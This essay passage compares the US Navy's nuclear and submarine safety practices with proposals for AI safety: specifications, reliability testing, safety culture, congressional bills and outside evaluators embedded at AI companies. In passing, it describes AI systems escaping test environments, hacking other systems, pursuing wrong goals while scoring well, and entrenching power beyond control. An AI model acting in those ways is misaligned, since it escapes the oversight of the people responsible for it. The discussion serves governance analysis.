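Achiam explained his reasons further in April 2023. He pointed out that businesses were already eager to hand decisions to AI with little human oversight, so an AI would not need to seize power by stealth or force, as many safety researchers fear. He concluded that safety work should assume AI will have power and should control how it uses that power in each domain. An AI that makes financial decisions, for example, needs limits that prevent ruinous losses. Researchers would have to learn each domain in detail to turn such limits into training objectives.

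Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary safety practices are necessary and that some AI companies fall well short of them. He doubts they would be sufficient, except perhaps by making a company realize it has to stop. He also points out that market demand is for general-purpose agents with loosely defined jobs. This is a serious problem for Achiam's argument, which starts from market demand.

By December 2023 Achiam was pleased that some alignment researchers had begun to write specifications. Byrnes thinks these researchers are wasting their time. Achiam has since served as OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment and, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, became its Chief Futurist in 2026.

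### How engineers get something right the first time

Byrnes describes the engineers' method roughly as follows:

1. They establish exactly what the device must do in every situation they care about.
2. They establish the conditions it will meet, such as heat, vibration and people trying to interfere with it.
3. They build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. The models include how likely each part is to fail and what would happen then, so they usually show a need for safety margins, backups and regular inspections.
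4. They compare the models with simulations and laboratory tests. They want a test to produce many measurements, not just a pass, because a mismatch with the model may reveal something nobody had thought of.
5. They test the complete device under realistic conditions, and again check the measurements against the predictions.
6. While they build it, they check the work against the specification and the specification against what the device is really for.
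7. They rely on competent people who care when nobody is watching, and on an organization that investigates faults and near misses, including those of its suppliers.

A team that understands its device well enough can sometimes do without a full test. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their sensor in the sun's corona before sending it there, but it worked.

AI writers admire SUBSAFE mostly for its checks of materials, workmanship and records, which come late in this sequence. Such checks can't make up for a bad specification, so even perfect records might not have saved Thresher. Sullivan's list of what had been wrong with the submarine began with deficient specifications, then went on to shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures.

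NASA (2002) found that the Navy based the specification for each new class of submarine on those for earlier classes, rather than writing it from first principles, and added lessons from designing, building and operating them. By then, formal risk management for new designs dealt mainly with risks to the programme, because the Navy believed the specifications already covered most safety hazards. This gives Achiam some support, because a poor first specification may be worth writing if people keep improving it. But the Navy learned some of its lessons by losing submarines, and Byrnes thinks there may be no second attempt with AGI.

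Other engineers would put less weight on the first attempt. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from refining and chemicals, describes reliability engineering as the long-term management of equipment failure, including near-miss investigations and maintenance planning. This work is more like running a chatbot already in use than sending a probe to the sun.

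### Why Byrnes answers both no and yes

Byrnes imagines someone who wants to make $250 billion with an AGI as capable as a top human. Jeff Bezos made about that much, so the owner tells the AGI to do what Bezos did and build an innovative company. Byrnes says nobody knows exactly what this AGI should be doing on any given day. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. The AGI would be valuable because it could discover such things for itself. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

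A specification for the sensors that Byrnes's colleagues worked on could require each one to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, as long as conditions stayed within a stated range. Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to write anything like that for an AGI's actions.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that the engineers' methods will have to apply to AGI eventually. People can test AGIs safely beforehand, but at some point these systems will have a real chance to spread, invent new technologies and entrench their power irreversibly, and they will have to behave well the first time. He knows of no other way to get a new system right on its first try in a new situation, and calls the methods the "bare minimum". An AGI's specification would presumably have to describe its motives or disposition instead of its actions. He doesn't know how to write it or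 test it, and says nobody is close.

He also doubts that any AI company has the ability, time, culture or even the wish to do this work, citing Yudkowsky's six dimensions. He therefore directs Achiam's complaint at OpenAI and its competitors, which are racing to build something that nobody knows how to engineer reliably. This conclusion depends on there being a point after which mistakes can't be corrected. If people can still switch AI systems off and repair them, the methods remain useful, but an AI company could learn more of them as it went along.

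### Two objections and several replies

Byrnes considers the objection that a specification need only list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He replies that nobody has the deep understanding needed to guarantee even that. He argues that an AGI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that obeys the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

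Byrnes is right that loopholes are a real difference from submarines, because an AI can look for gaps in its specification and a submarine's parts don't. He is less convincing about the spirit of a rule. People who agree on the spirit still disagree about particular cases, and a long document records how its writers settled them. Testers need that record even if the AI does not. One commenter pointed out that AI companies already write such documents for products like ChatGPT, covering requests for bioweapons, medical advice and much else, and that the documents keep getting longer. The commenter agreed with Byrnes about AGI but thought this experience explained why many people find his view counterintuitive.

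The other objection Byrnes considers is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can proceed by trial and error. He replies that a safe test will still differ enormously from a world in which millions of AGIs work together at great speed. He compares this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show whether the full-size bomb was safe. But by his own account, tests are meant to produce measurements to compare with a model. Small explosions would help physicists who had a model of how the air heats up. Gradual progress in AI could help in the same way if somebody had a model of how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

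Several readers argued that reliability engineering could still play a smaller role. One suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, just as car makers improve cars without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. He was willing to believe that a language model could do a specific thing correctly 99.99 per cent of the time in familiar circumstances, but he said nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

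Another reader proposed redundancy. If 99.9 per cent of a data centre's AIs were well aligned, they could check one another, and engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The benefit depends on the AIs failing independently. If three checkers each independently fail one time in a thousand, all three fail together once in a billion. If a tenth of their failures come from a shared fault, they fail together about once in ten thousand. Copies of one model probably share most of their faults, which is the problem Scharre described in weapons that run the same software.

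The most useful replies reduce how much engineers must specify. One reader recommended Leveson's methods, because engineers who start from the losses they want to prevent need not specify everything the system does. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tried this type of hazard analysis in three case studies of AI product development. One hazard it identified was an analyst not having enough time to review a dataset and set safety requirements before launch. Byrnes would say that listing unwanted outcomes does not show how to prevent them in an AGI, and for many outcomes that is true.

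Anton Troynikov avoids this difficulty by focusing on the AI's physical surroundings rather than the AI itself. He suggests measures such as limits on computing power and electricity, and a switch, isolated from any network, that can cut the power to a data centre. Engineers could specify and test the switch without predicting what the AI will do, and they could tell when they were about to lose the ability to use it. But the switch would protect people only while the AI stayed in that data centre, and only if somebody decided in time to use it.

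A reader who had worked on large cloud systems warned that, beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last in money, features and speed of change. The reader expected a company willing to make them to lose to its competitors. Naval Reactors' main contractors, which earned no bonus for finishing early, were under much less competitive pressure.

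### A hull fitting and a refund agent

Comparing a submarine part with an existing AI agent shows which of the engineers' requirements AI fails to meet. Each electrical cable that passes through a submarine's hull needs a fitting that keeps seawater out. The specification for these fittings, the US Military's *MIL-DTL-24231 Revision E* (2013), is 40 pages long and has separate sections for requirements and verification. EverySpec's *MIL-DTL-24231E, Detail Specification* (2013) lists connectors, plugs and hull inserts among the parts it covers.

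A simplified requirement for such a fitting would be that it must not leak at a specified pressure, for a specified time, within a specified temperature range. To verify this, a laboratory would pressurize sample fittings and look for water. If the samples pass, engineers can trust the untested fittings because they know how metal and seals behave and have reason to think the rest are the same as the samples. One purpose of objective quality evidence is to document that the untested fittings came from the right material and process.

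In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) seriously attempt what Achiam wanted. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control, and turned the principles these fields share into twelve measures of an agent's reliability. They tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The agent must check the customer's identity, get the amounts right, make no unauthorized changes and resist customers who try to talk it out of the rules.

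Those rules are about as clear as "no leaks", so for a narrow job the specification is not the main problem. Verification is much harder. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agent's tools fail. One measure, consistency of outcome, is the average over all tasks of:

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures repeatability, not skill. Four successes and one failure score 0.36.

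Across models released over two years, agents' accuracy rose a good deal, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. This sensitivity to wording supports Byrnes. An engineer who specifies a hull fitting knows that pressure and temperature matter and that the wording of the order does not, but nobody has a comparable list of what matters for a language model.

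The small number of tests is also a problem. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26 and ran each five times, for 130 runs in total. Even if an agent broke no rules in all 130, the rule of thumb used earlier for naval reactors would put the upper limit on its true violation rate at about 2.3 per cent. Repeated runs of the same task are also weaker evidence than that calculation assumes. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Manufacturers could not show that they meet this target by test flights alone, so they have to argue from an understanding of the parts.

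A further difficulty, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), is that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that does something terrible in 1 per cent of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that makes a trivial error in 4 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues recognize the danger of averages and keep safety out of their overall score. They also use a language model to judge violations and acknowledge that it may be unreliable too.

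| What the engineers need | Hull fitting | Refund agent | AGI running a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of what it must do | No leak at a stated pressure | The right refund to the right person, and no other changes | Nobody can write one in advance |
| A list of the conditions that matter | Pressure, temperature, time | Incomplete, since mere rewording can change the result | Unknown, and the AGI may change them |
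| A reason to trust untested cases | Known physics and records of manufacture | Mainly that they resemble the tested ones | None so far |
| A realistic full test | Pressure tests, then sea trials | A trial in which staff check every refund | Not without taking the risk itself |

The comparison supports Byrnes's conclusion, but his example of an AGI Bezos makes the missing specification look like the main obstacle. The refund agent has a usable specification and still fails on the conditions and on the reasons to trust untested cases. Achiam's hundreds of pages would therefore not be enough even for some of today's products, though they would give testers something to test against. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and whether an agent has the right goals, and they warn that an agent could score well while pursuing the wrong goals.

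### Manheim's obstacles and the Navy of the 1950s

David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) is about the people who would have to use such methods. Manheim thinks safety culture is critical because without it most other safeguards turn into box-ticking, as when car companies cheated on emissions tests. But Manheim sees many obstacles to building that culture in AI. Whether the Navy faced the same obstacles in the 1950s depends on whether one considers flooding, an old danger, or reactors, which were new.

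A safety culture usually needs agreement about the risks, and people in AI do not agree about them. Submariners agreed about the risk of flooding. The risks of reactors were less familiar, but Rickover did not need a consensus because he had the authority to set radiation limits lower than the rules required.

Manheim also argues that people pay attention to dangers they meet often or might suffer from themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Submarine crews faced flooding as a common, immediate danger to themselves. Many of the people who worked ashore shared that danger. Sullivan told Congress that designers and senior managers routinely went on sea trials, and 17 of the dead on Thresher were civilians. Engineers at AI companies take no comparable personal risk when a model is released.

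The reactors of the 1950s are a closer match. The Navy had never had a reactor accident, and a bad one in port could have harmed people ashore. Rickover's office was strict anyway, and he had steam pipe of the wrong type torn out of Nautilus. So a strong safety culture can develop around a rare and unfamiliar danger, although it helped that the crew had to live beside the reactor. Personal danger does not guarantee such a culture, however, as the handling of Thresher's pipe joints shows.

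Routines are another difficulty. Most safety cultures rely on checklists and exercises that deal with present dangers, and Manheim thinks most AI risks do not suit them. Work on hulls and pipes is repetitive, so the Navy could write routines for it, though it did not do this well enough before 1963. When the Navy built its first reactors, its position was closer to that of AI companies now. Rickover said in 1954 that no rule book covered development.

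The Navy later used compulsory annual training to keep a rare disaster in people's minds. Staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers NASA's loss of Challenger, so an organization can learn from a disaster it did not suffer. An AI company could easily copy this training, but it would help less against a catastrophe that has never happened to anyone.

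Manheim's next obstacle is the norms that AI companies inherit from academia and start-ups. Academic norms favour openness and include little habit of considering the risks of one's own work, while start-up culture encourages companies to "move fast and break things". Manheim adds that AI companies do not hire people for their interest in safety. The Navy of the 1950s mostly avoided this obstacle, since it had military discipline and secrecy, and Rickover chose and trained his own staff.

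But the Navy did have trouble putting safety first. Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where everyone understands that a safety problem stops work. Thresher went to sea despite bad test results, so the submarine force of that time did not meet this standard.

Manheim and the Navy differ on whether a safety culture has to come before rules and audits. Manheim expects audits to be most useful once a company already cares about safety. *From Silos to Systems* describes a similar circular problem, in which hazard analysis could help build a safety culture, but only a company that already values safety will pay for it. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy embeds its culture through non-negotiable requirements, audits and annual training, which suggests that rules can come first. However, he was defending his own programme, and the same rules did not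 prevent the complacency of the 1980s.

Outsiders also have to judge an organization's safety culture partly from its paperwork. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Manheim and discusses audits of AI companies, the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by visiting them and reviewing documents and procedures. Manheim sees some near-term use for audits even at companies that don't care about safety, because the audits could make the lack of safety common knowledge. Someone would have to publish the results for that to happen.

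## Testimony, bills and company oversight that draw on nuclear precedents

Sullivan told Congress that rules can come before a safety culture. If so, the people who can impose rules are best placed to start. In the last months of 2026, members of Congress proposed bills to control frontier AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. When the people behind these efforts cite an example to follow, it tends to be a bank, a civil nuclear plant or a weapons factory. The Navy has explained its methods to Congress at length, and they could have used that account.

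### What the Navy told Congress

Two of the most useful hearings followed other organizations' accidents. On 24 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover described his programme to a House subcommittee, including its conservative reactor design, its selection and training of operators, and its frequent inspections. He complained that people expected him to have a "simple, easy gimmick", and said that no single element of the programme would work without the others. In October 2003, after the loss of Columbia, Sullivan described SUBSAFE to another committee. His much narrower testimony covered one hazard, the records that count as proof, and the offices that must agree before a submarine is certified.

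Sullivan's testimony is more useful than Rickover's to someone drafting an AI bill. A bill can require a record of every safety test and name the officials who must agree to a release. It can't easily require everything Rickover described, because much of that depended on experts who stayed for decades. Rickover may also have overstated how much the parts of his system depended on one another, since he had an interest in persuading Congress not to change any of them. The Navy also gets good results from SUBSAFE, which divides the authority that Naval Reactors gives to one director.

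On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new civil agency to license the most capable AI models. In a well-known nuclear reference, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, also a civil body, as a precedent for international oversight. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They have little to do with submarines, because the standard inspection agreement lets a country withdraw material from their checks while using it for naval propulsion.

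### An unsigned framework from November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper published in November, cites a longer list of precedents. It objects that companies decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes a government scale of hazards, federal examiners inside the companies, and stricter rules for AI that the military uses.

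The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish the scale within six months.

The scale draws partly on how the Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities. An accident could do serious harm beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, within the site at Category 2, and only close to the work at Category 3. The category depends mainly on how much of each radioactive material the building holds, which staff can measure. Testers can't measure an AI model's ability to help make a biological weapon as directly. They have to estimate it from a sample of tasks, and someone may later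 find a way to get better results from the same model.

The Energy Department rule that requires these categories exempts work done under the director of Naval Reactors, the post Rickover once held. The exemption doesn't make the categories a bad model, but it means the Navy's nuclear safety record can't count as evidence for them.

The scale is also modeled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous work and which the framework credits to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had already borrowed this idea in 2023 for its own AI Safety Levels, so the new element is that the government would write the scale. The framework leaves open who would assign each AI model a level. The choice matters because a company would have the same reason to argue for a low level as the managers in Arnold's biology example.

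The framework bases its examiners on the federal inspectors who work on site at large banks and nuclear power plants. A team at each leading AI company would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

SUBSAFE also has a deliberately narrow scope, which has helped it, but "national security" is a much looser limit than flooding. Excluding business decisions could also cause trouble, because a release date is a business decision, and an examiner who thought a model needed another month of work would be interfering with it. The framework expects examiners to "identify and address" risks but gives them no stated power to stop work.

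The framework also mentions the Defense Contract Management Agency, a Pentagon agency whose staff oversee weapons production inside factories. They act for the customer and can refuse a defective product. A federal examiner would not have that leverage over a company that sells mostly to the public. The Navy's supervisors in private shipyards would have been a better example, because a submarine needs their approval to go to sea.

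The last part of the framework would require documented risk assessments and independent tests of military AI systems before deployment. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented what their systems can do could face civil liability.

One objection in the framework is that legal protections written for ordinary weapons can shield AI companies. This probably refers to the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If Byrnes is right that nobody can write a precise specification for a highly capable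 AI, its maker might struggle to use this defence, so the gap in the law may be smaller than the framework suggests, at least for the most general systems.

Most of these comparisons match a mechanism to a counterpart in AI. The framework doesn't cover where conditions differ, and the comparisons would be stronger if it did. It also has no plan for staffing the examiner teams, and Rickover's warning about picking out single elements applies here. His shipyard representatives were useful partly because they reported to a headquarters whose engineers could understand what they found. Examiners at an AI company would need the same support, from people whom AI companies also want to hire.

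### Bills that would let the government block a release

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
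- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, not the government, would do the checking.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organizations, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors mention no nuclear or naval precedent in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces their outline. Jacobs says in it, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Naval Reactors would be an awkward precedent for that principle because it builds its own reactors and writes and enforces their safety standards. Jacobs could answer that Naval Reactors is a government office with no shareholders, but SUBSAFE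 would be a better precedent for her to cite.

Another sponsor, the Republican Celeste Maloy, did not mention the Navy but came closer to its thinking. She said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. SUBSAFE similarly requires the people who want to take a submarine to sea to produce the evidence. SAFE and FRONTIER, the two bills whose stop powers are described in most detail, seem to differ from SUBSAFE on what happens when the evidence is merely incomplete.

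Under SUBSAFE, a missing record is enough to stop the boat, whereas the emergency power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act put the burden of justifying a restriction on the government. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a company that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating the order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The July text also made this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill.

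The difference makes sense because the Navy owns its submarines, and a programme manager who loses an argument over a certificate can't sue. An AI company, however, has property and legal rights, and a government that could halt its business without explanation might abuse that power. But an emergency order is a poor substitute for a certificate, because officials can justify the order only with evidence that a model is dangerous. The models that worry people most may be those that nobody has tested well enough to produce such evidence.

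A licence shifts the burden to the company, which must get approval before it releases anything. On this point, the MONITOR Act is closer to SUBSAFE than the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers are, although Hashim and his co-writers consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills overall. They think MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. Whether a licence would work as well as SUBSAFE's certificate depends on the standard for granting it. If nobody can say what evidence is sufficient, officials will either approve everything or decide each case on instinct.

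One advantage of the SAFE AI Act is that its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which means a model can do harm before its release. SUBSAFE has separate approvals for sea trials and unrestricted operation, and a bill could likewise require one approval for internal use and another for public release.

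The draft also covers the speed of AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's AI centre could make companies state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. SUBSAFE has no such rules. Naval Reactors chose its own cautious pace, and no rival American office was building submarine reactors.

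Hashim and his co-writers think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Navy set up SUBSAFE much faster, but it was giving orders to its own people about pipes and welds it already understood, so a new regulator would probably be slower. Even so, the gap is large enough that the sponsors could reasonably look for a measure that starts sooner. One candidate is keeping a record of each safety test, which a company can do before anyone agrees on what counts as passing.

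An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have created an AI testing programme inside the Energy Department, which also houses Naval Reactors. The programme would be compulsory for developers whose systems pass a set threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit the most powerful models for testing before selling them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists its purposes as giving Congress data and basing regulation on "empirical testing".

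The Energy Department is a sensible place for such a programme because it has secure laboratories and people who understand weapons. But Naval Reactors owes its independence mainly to its director's protected term and direct access to the two departmental secretaries. None of the published descriptions of these bills mentions comparable protection for the head of an AI testing programme.

The protection could matter soon. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. Reporting outside the official chain is not always a fault. Rickover's representatives did it every week, but their reports went to the person responsible for the reactors'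 safety. Evaluators who report informally to political officials may come under pressure to soften an inconvenient finding, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have already brought in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and likened them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

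The comparison with bank examiners refers to a real civilian mechanism. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site throughout the year and see internal records. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but the law keeps most of what the examiners find confidential. METR's staff have this kind of access but no legal power to stop anything, and they can tell the public far more than a bank examiner can.

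Naval Reactors' field representatives are closer to the examiners than METR is, since they worked for an authority that could give orders and their reports went privately to its director:

| Resident | Who employs them | What they can see | Who can stop the work | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors representative | Naval Reactors | Daily work in the yard or laboratory | The director | The director, in private |
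| Bank examiner | A banking regulator | The bank's internal records | The regulator, by order | The regulator and the bank |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR | Much of what an employee can | Anthropic | The public, after any redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organizations | What the agreed scope allows | OpenAI | The public, after any redactions or delay |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | The government | Models before internal use and before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The regulator, presumably |
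| Examiners in the November framework | The government | All facilities and models | Not stated | Not stated |

Private findings can go unheeded even when the regulator has the power to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen much of what was wrong but had not forced the bank to fix it in time. The warnings were confidential. Publishing them might have made the bank act sooner, but it might also have frightened depositors into withdrawing their money earlier.

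METR has shown that it will publish an unwelcome finding. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for a review of that argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published the review in May, along with an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

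METR's criticism resembles the written dissents at Naval Reactors, and may be better in one respect, because outsiders can read both sides. METR was criticizing the argument, and a badly supported conclusion may still be true. Under SUBSAFE, inadequate support would have been enough to keep a submarine from diving, but METR's finding had no such effect on the model.

Redactions are a more serious limit than they first appear. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, and a company with dangerous technical secrets should keep some of them. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement where they would most like to check it.

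A government resident could pass such evidence to officials without publishing it, which is a strong argument for arrangements like the SAFE AI Act's. Rickover's representatives worked the same way, and the public did not see their reports. Naval secrecy was acceptable partly because Congress had its own sources of information about the programme. A bill that places government evaluators inside AI companies would need some equivalent, or the public would have to trust the regulator instead of METR.

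Outside evaluators also depend on AI companies for access. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies select. It proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they need not rely on the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) made a related complaint, that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security.

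Hashim et al. report that the White House has given companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This requirement does little to address the Federation's objection if each company picks its own auditor. A shipyard can't choose the naval officials who inspect its submarines or replace them with friendlier ones.

Evaluators may not be trusted even if they are independent of the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI risk. Evaluators with those ties might exaggerate a danger, while evaluators chosen by a company might play one down. The Navy has an advantage here because its inspectors can point to a record, such as a pressure test showing that a pipe leaked, which people with opposite views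 of nuclear power can both accept.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has proposed placing European safety teams inside frontier companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is sufficient, because the companies still largely define what they are complying with. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them.

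That proposal is modest, and it identifies a weakness in the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator inside an AI company, even one with excellent access, may be checking the company's conduct against its own policy, whereas a naval representative checks a weld against a requirement that the shipyard did not write. A record of when and why a company stopped testing would at least let a later reviewer see what the company had decided. SUBSAFE keeps such a record when a specialist accepts work that misses a specification, but its rules also specify which specialist may do so.

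### Appeals to the nuclear industry

In October 2026 the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj also made the nuclear comparison for general readers, in the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. It argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another". If one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and a disaster at one could damage them all. Bhardwaj wants the companies to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and offers the civil nuclear industry's success in regulating itself as a blueprint, but still considers government regulation essential.

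American nuclear utilities regulate themselves mainly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced people from other utilities, and gives the plant's executives a confidential grade. The grade also affects what the utility pays for insurance. In his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that the owners of well-run plants had a strong interest in correcting the bad ones.

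The institute's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus, and many other veterans of Rickover's programme joined the industry. They brought naval ideas about training and discipline into plants that the Navy did not control. The institute is therefore among the better evidence that some of Rickover's practices can survive outside the Navy. The evidence is mixed on his claim that the elements of his approach don't work separately. The utilities adopted parts of it without the authority he had over design, and plant safety improved over the following decades, but stricter government rules after Three Mile Island also contributed to that improvement.

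AI companies would find the institute harder to copy than the phrase about hostages suggests. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so one utility lost nothing by showing another how it ran its control room. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, so each would be reluctant to let the other's engineers inspect its research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut a plant whose owner ignored the institute. The utilities had just seen an accident at one company turn the public against all of them, whereas Bhardwaj is asking AI companies to cooperate before such an accident.

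Some nuclear industry practices could still transfer to AI. Companies could share reports of small failures through a neutral body that removes trade secrets, much as nuclear utilities share reports of faulty valves. Insurers could charge more to cover a model if its maker refused inspection. Neither measure requires rivals to inspect one another's offices, though insurers would need some basis for setting the price.

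A former safety lead at OpenAI also called that month for rules like those for nuclear plants, Engadget reported. This is again a civil model, but a broader one, because nuclear plants are subject to several kinds of rules. An operator needs a licence before starting a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then keeps resident inspectors at the site. For AI, a licence requirement would look something like the MONITOR Act, and resident inspectors would look something like the SAFE AI Act. Someone who wants nuclear-style rules could support either bill, or could want both mechanisms together.

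## Studies and critics of the nuclear analogy in AI policy

Academic researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but rarely with the Navy's use of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear world. It does not mention naval propulsion, Rickover, or SUBSAFE, even in its search terms and references.

### How Hatz chose and sorted the works

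Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports. The searches paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear technology", "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Works had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Hatz excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

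These rules partly explain why the Navy is absent from the review. SUBSAFE guards against flooding, so an article about it may not contain any of the search terms. McLemore and Jimenez published their call for a naval AI Rickover as magazine commentary, which Hatz was not looking for. Scharre, Ding and Manheim appear in the review, but for other work: Scharre for a report on arms control, Ding for research on sharing nuclear safety technology with rival states, and Manheim for a proposal on AI auditing.

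The rules also favour people who find the comparison useful. They exclude critics who reject it outright without studying a nuclear case or recommending anything, although Hatz cites several. The 43 works therefore can't show how widely researchers accept the analogy.

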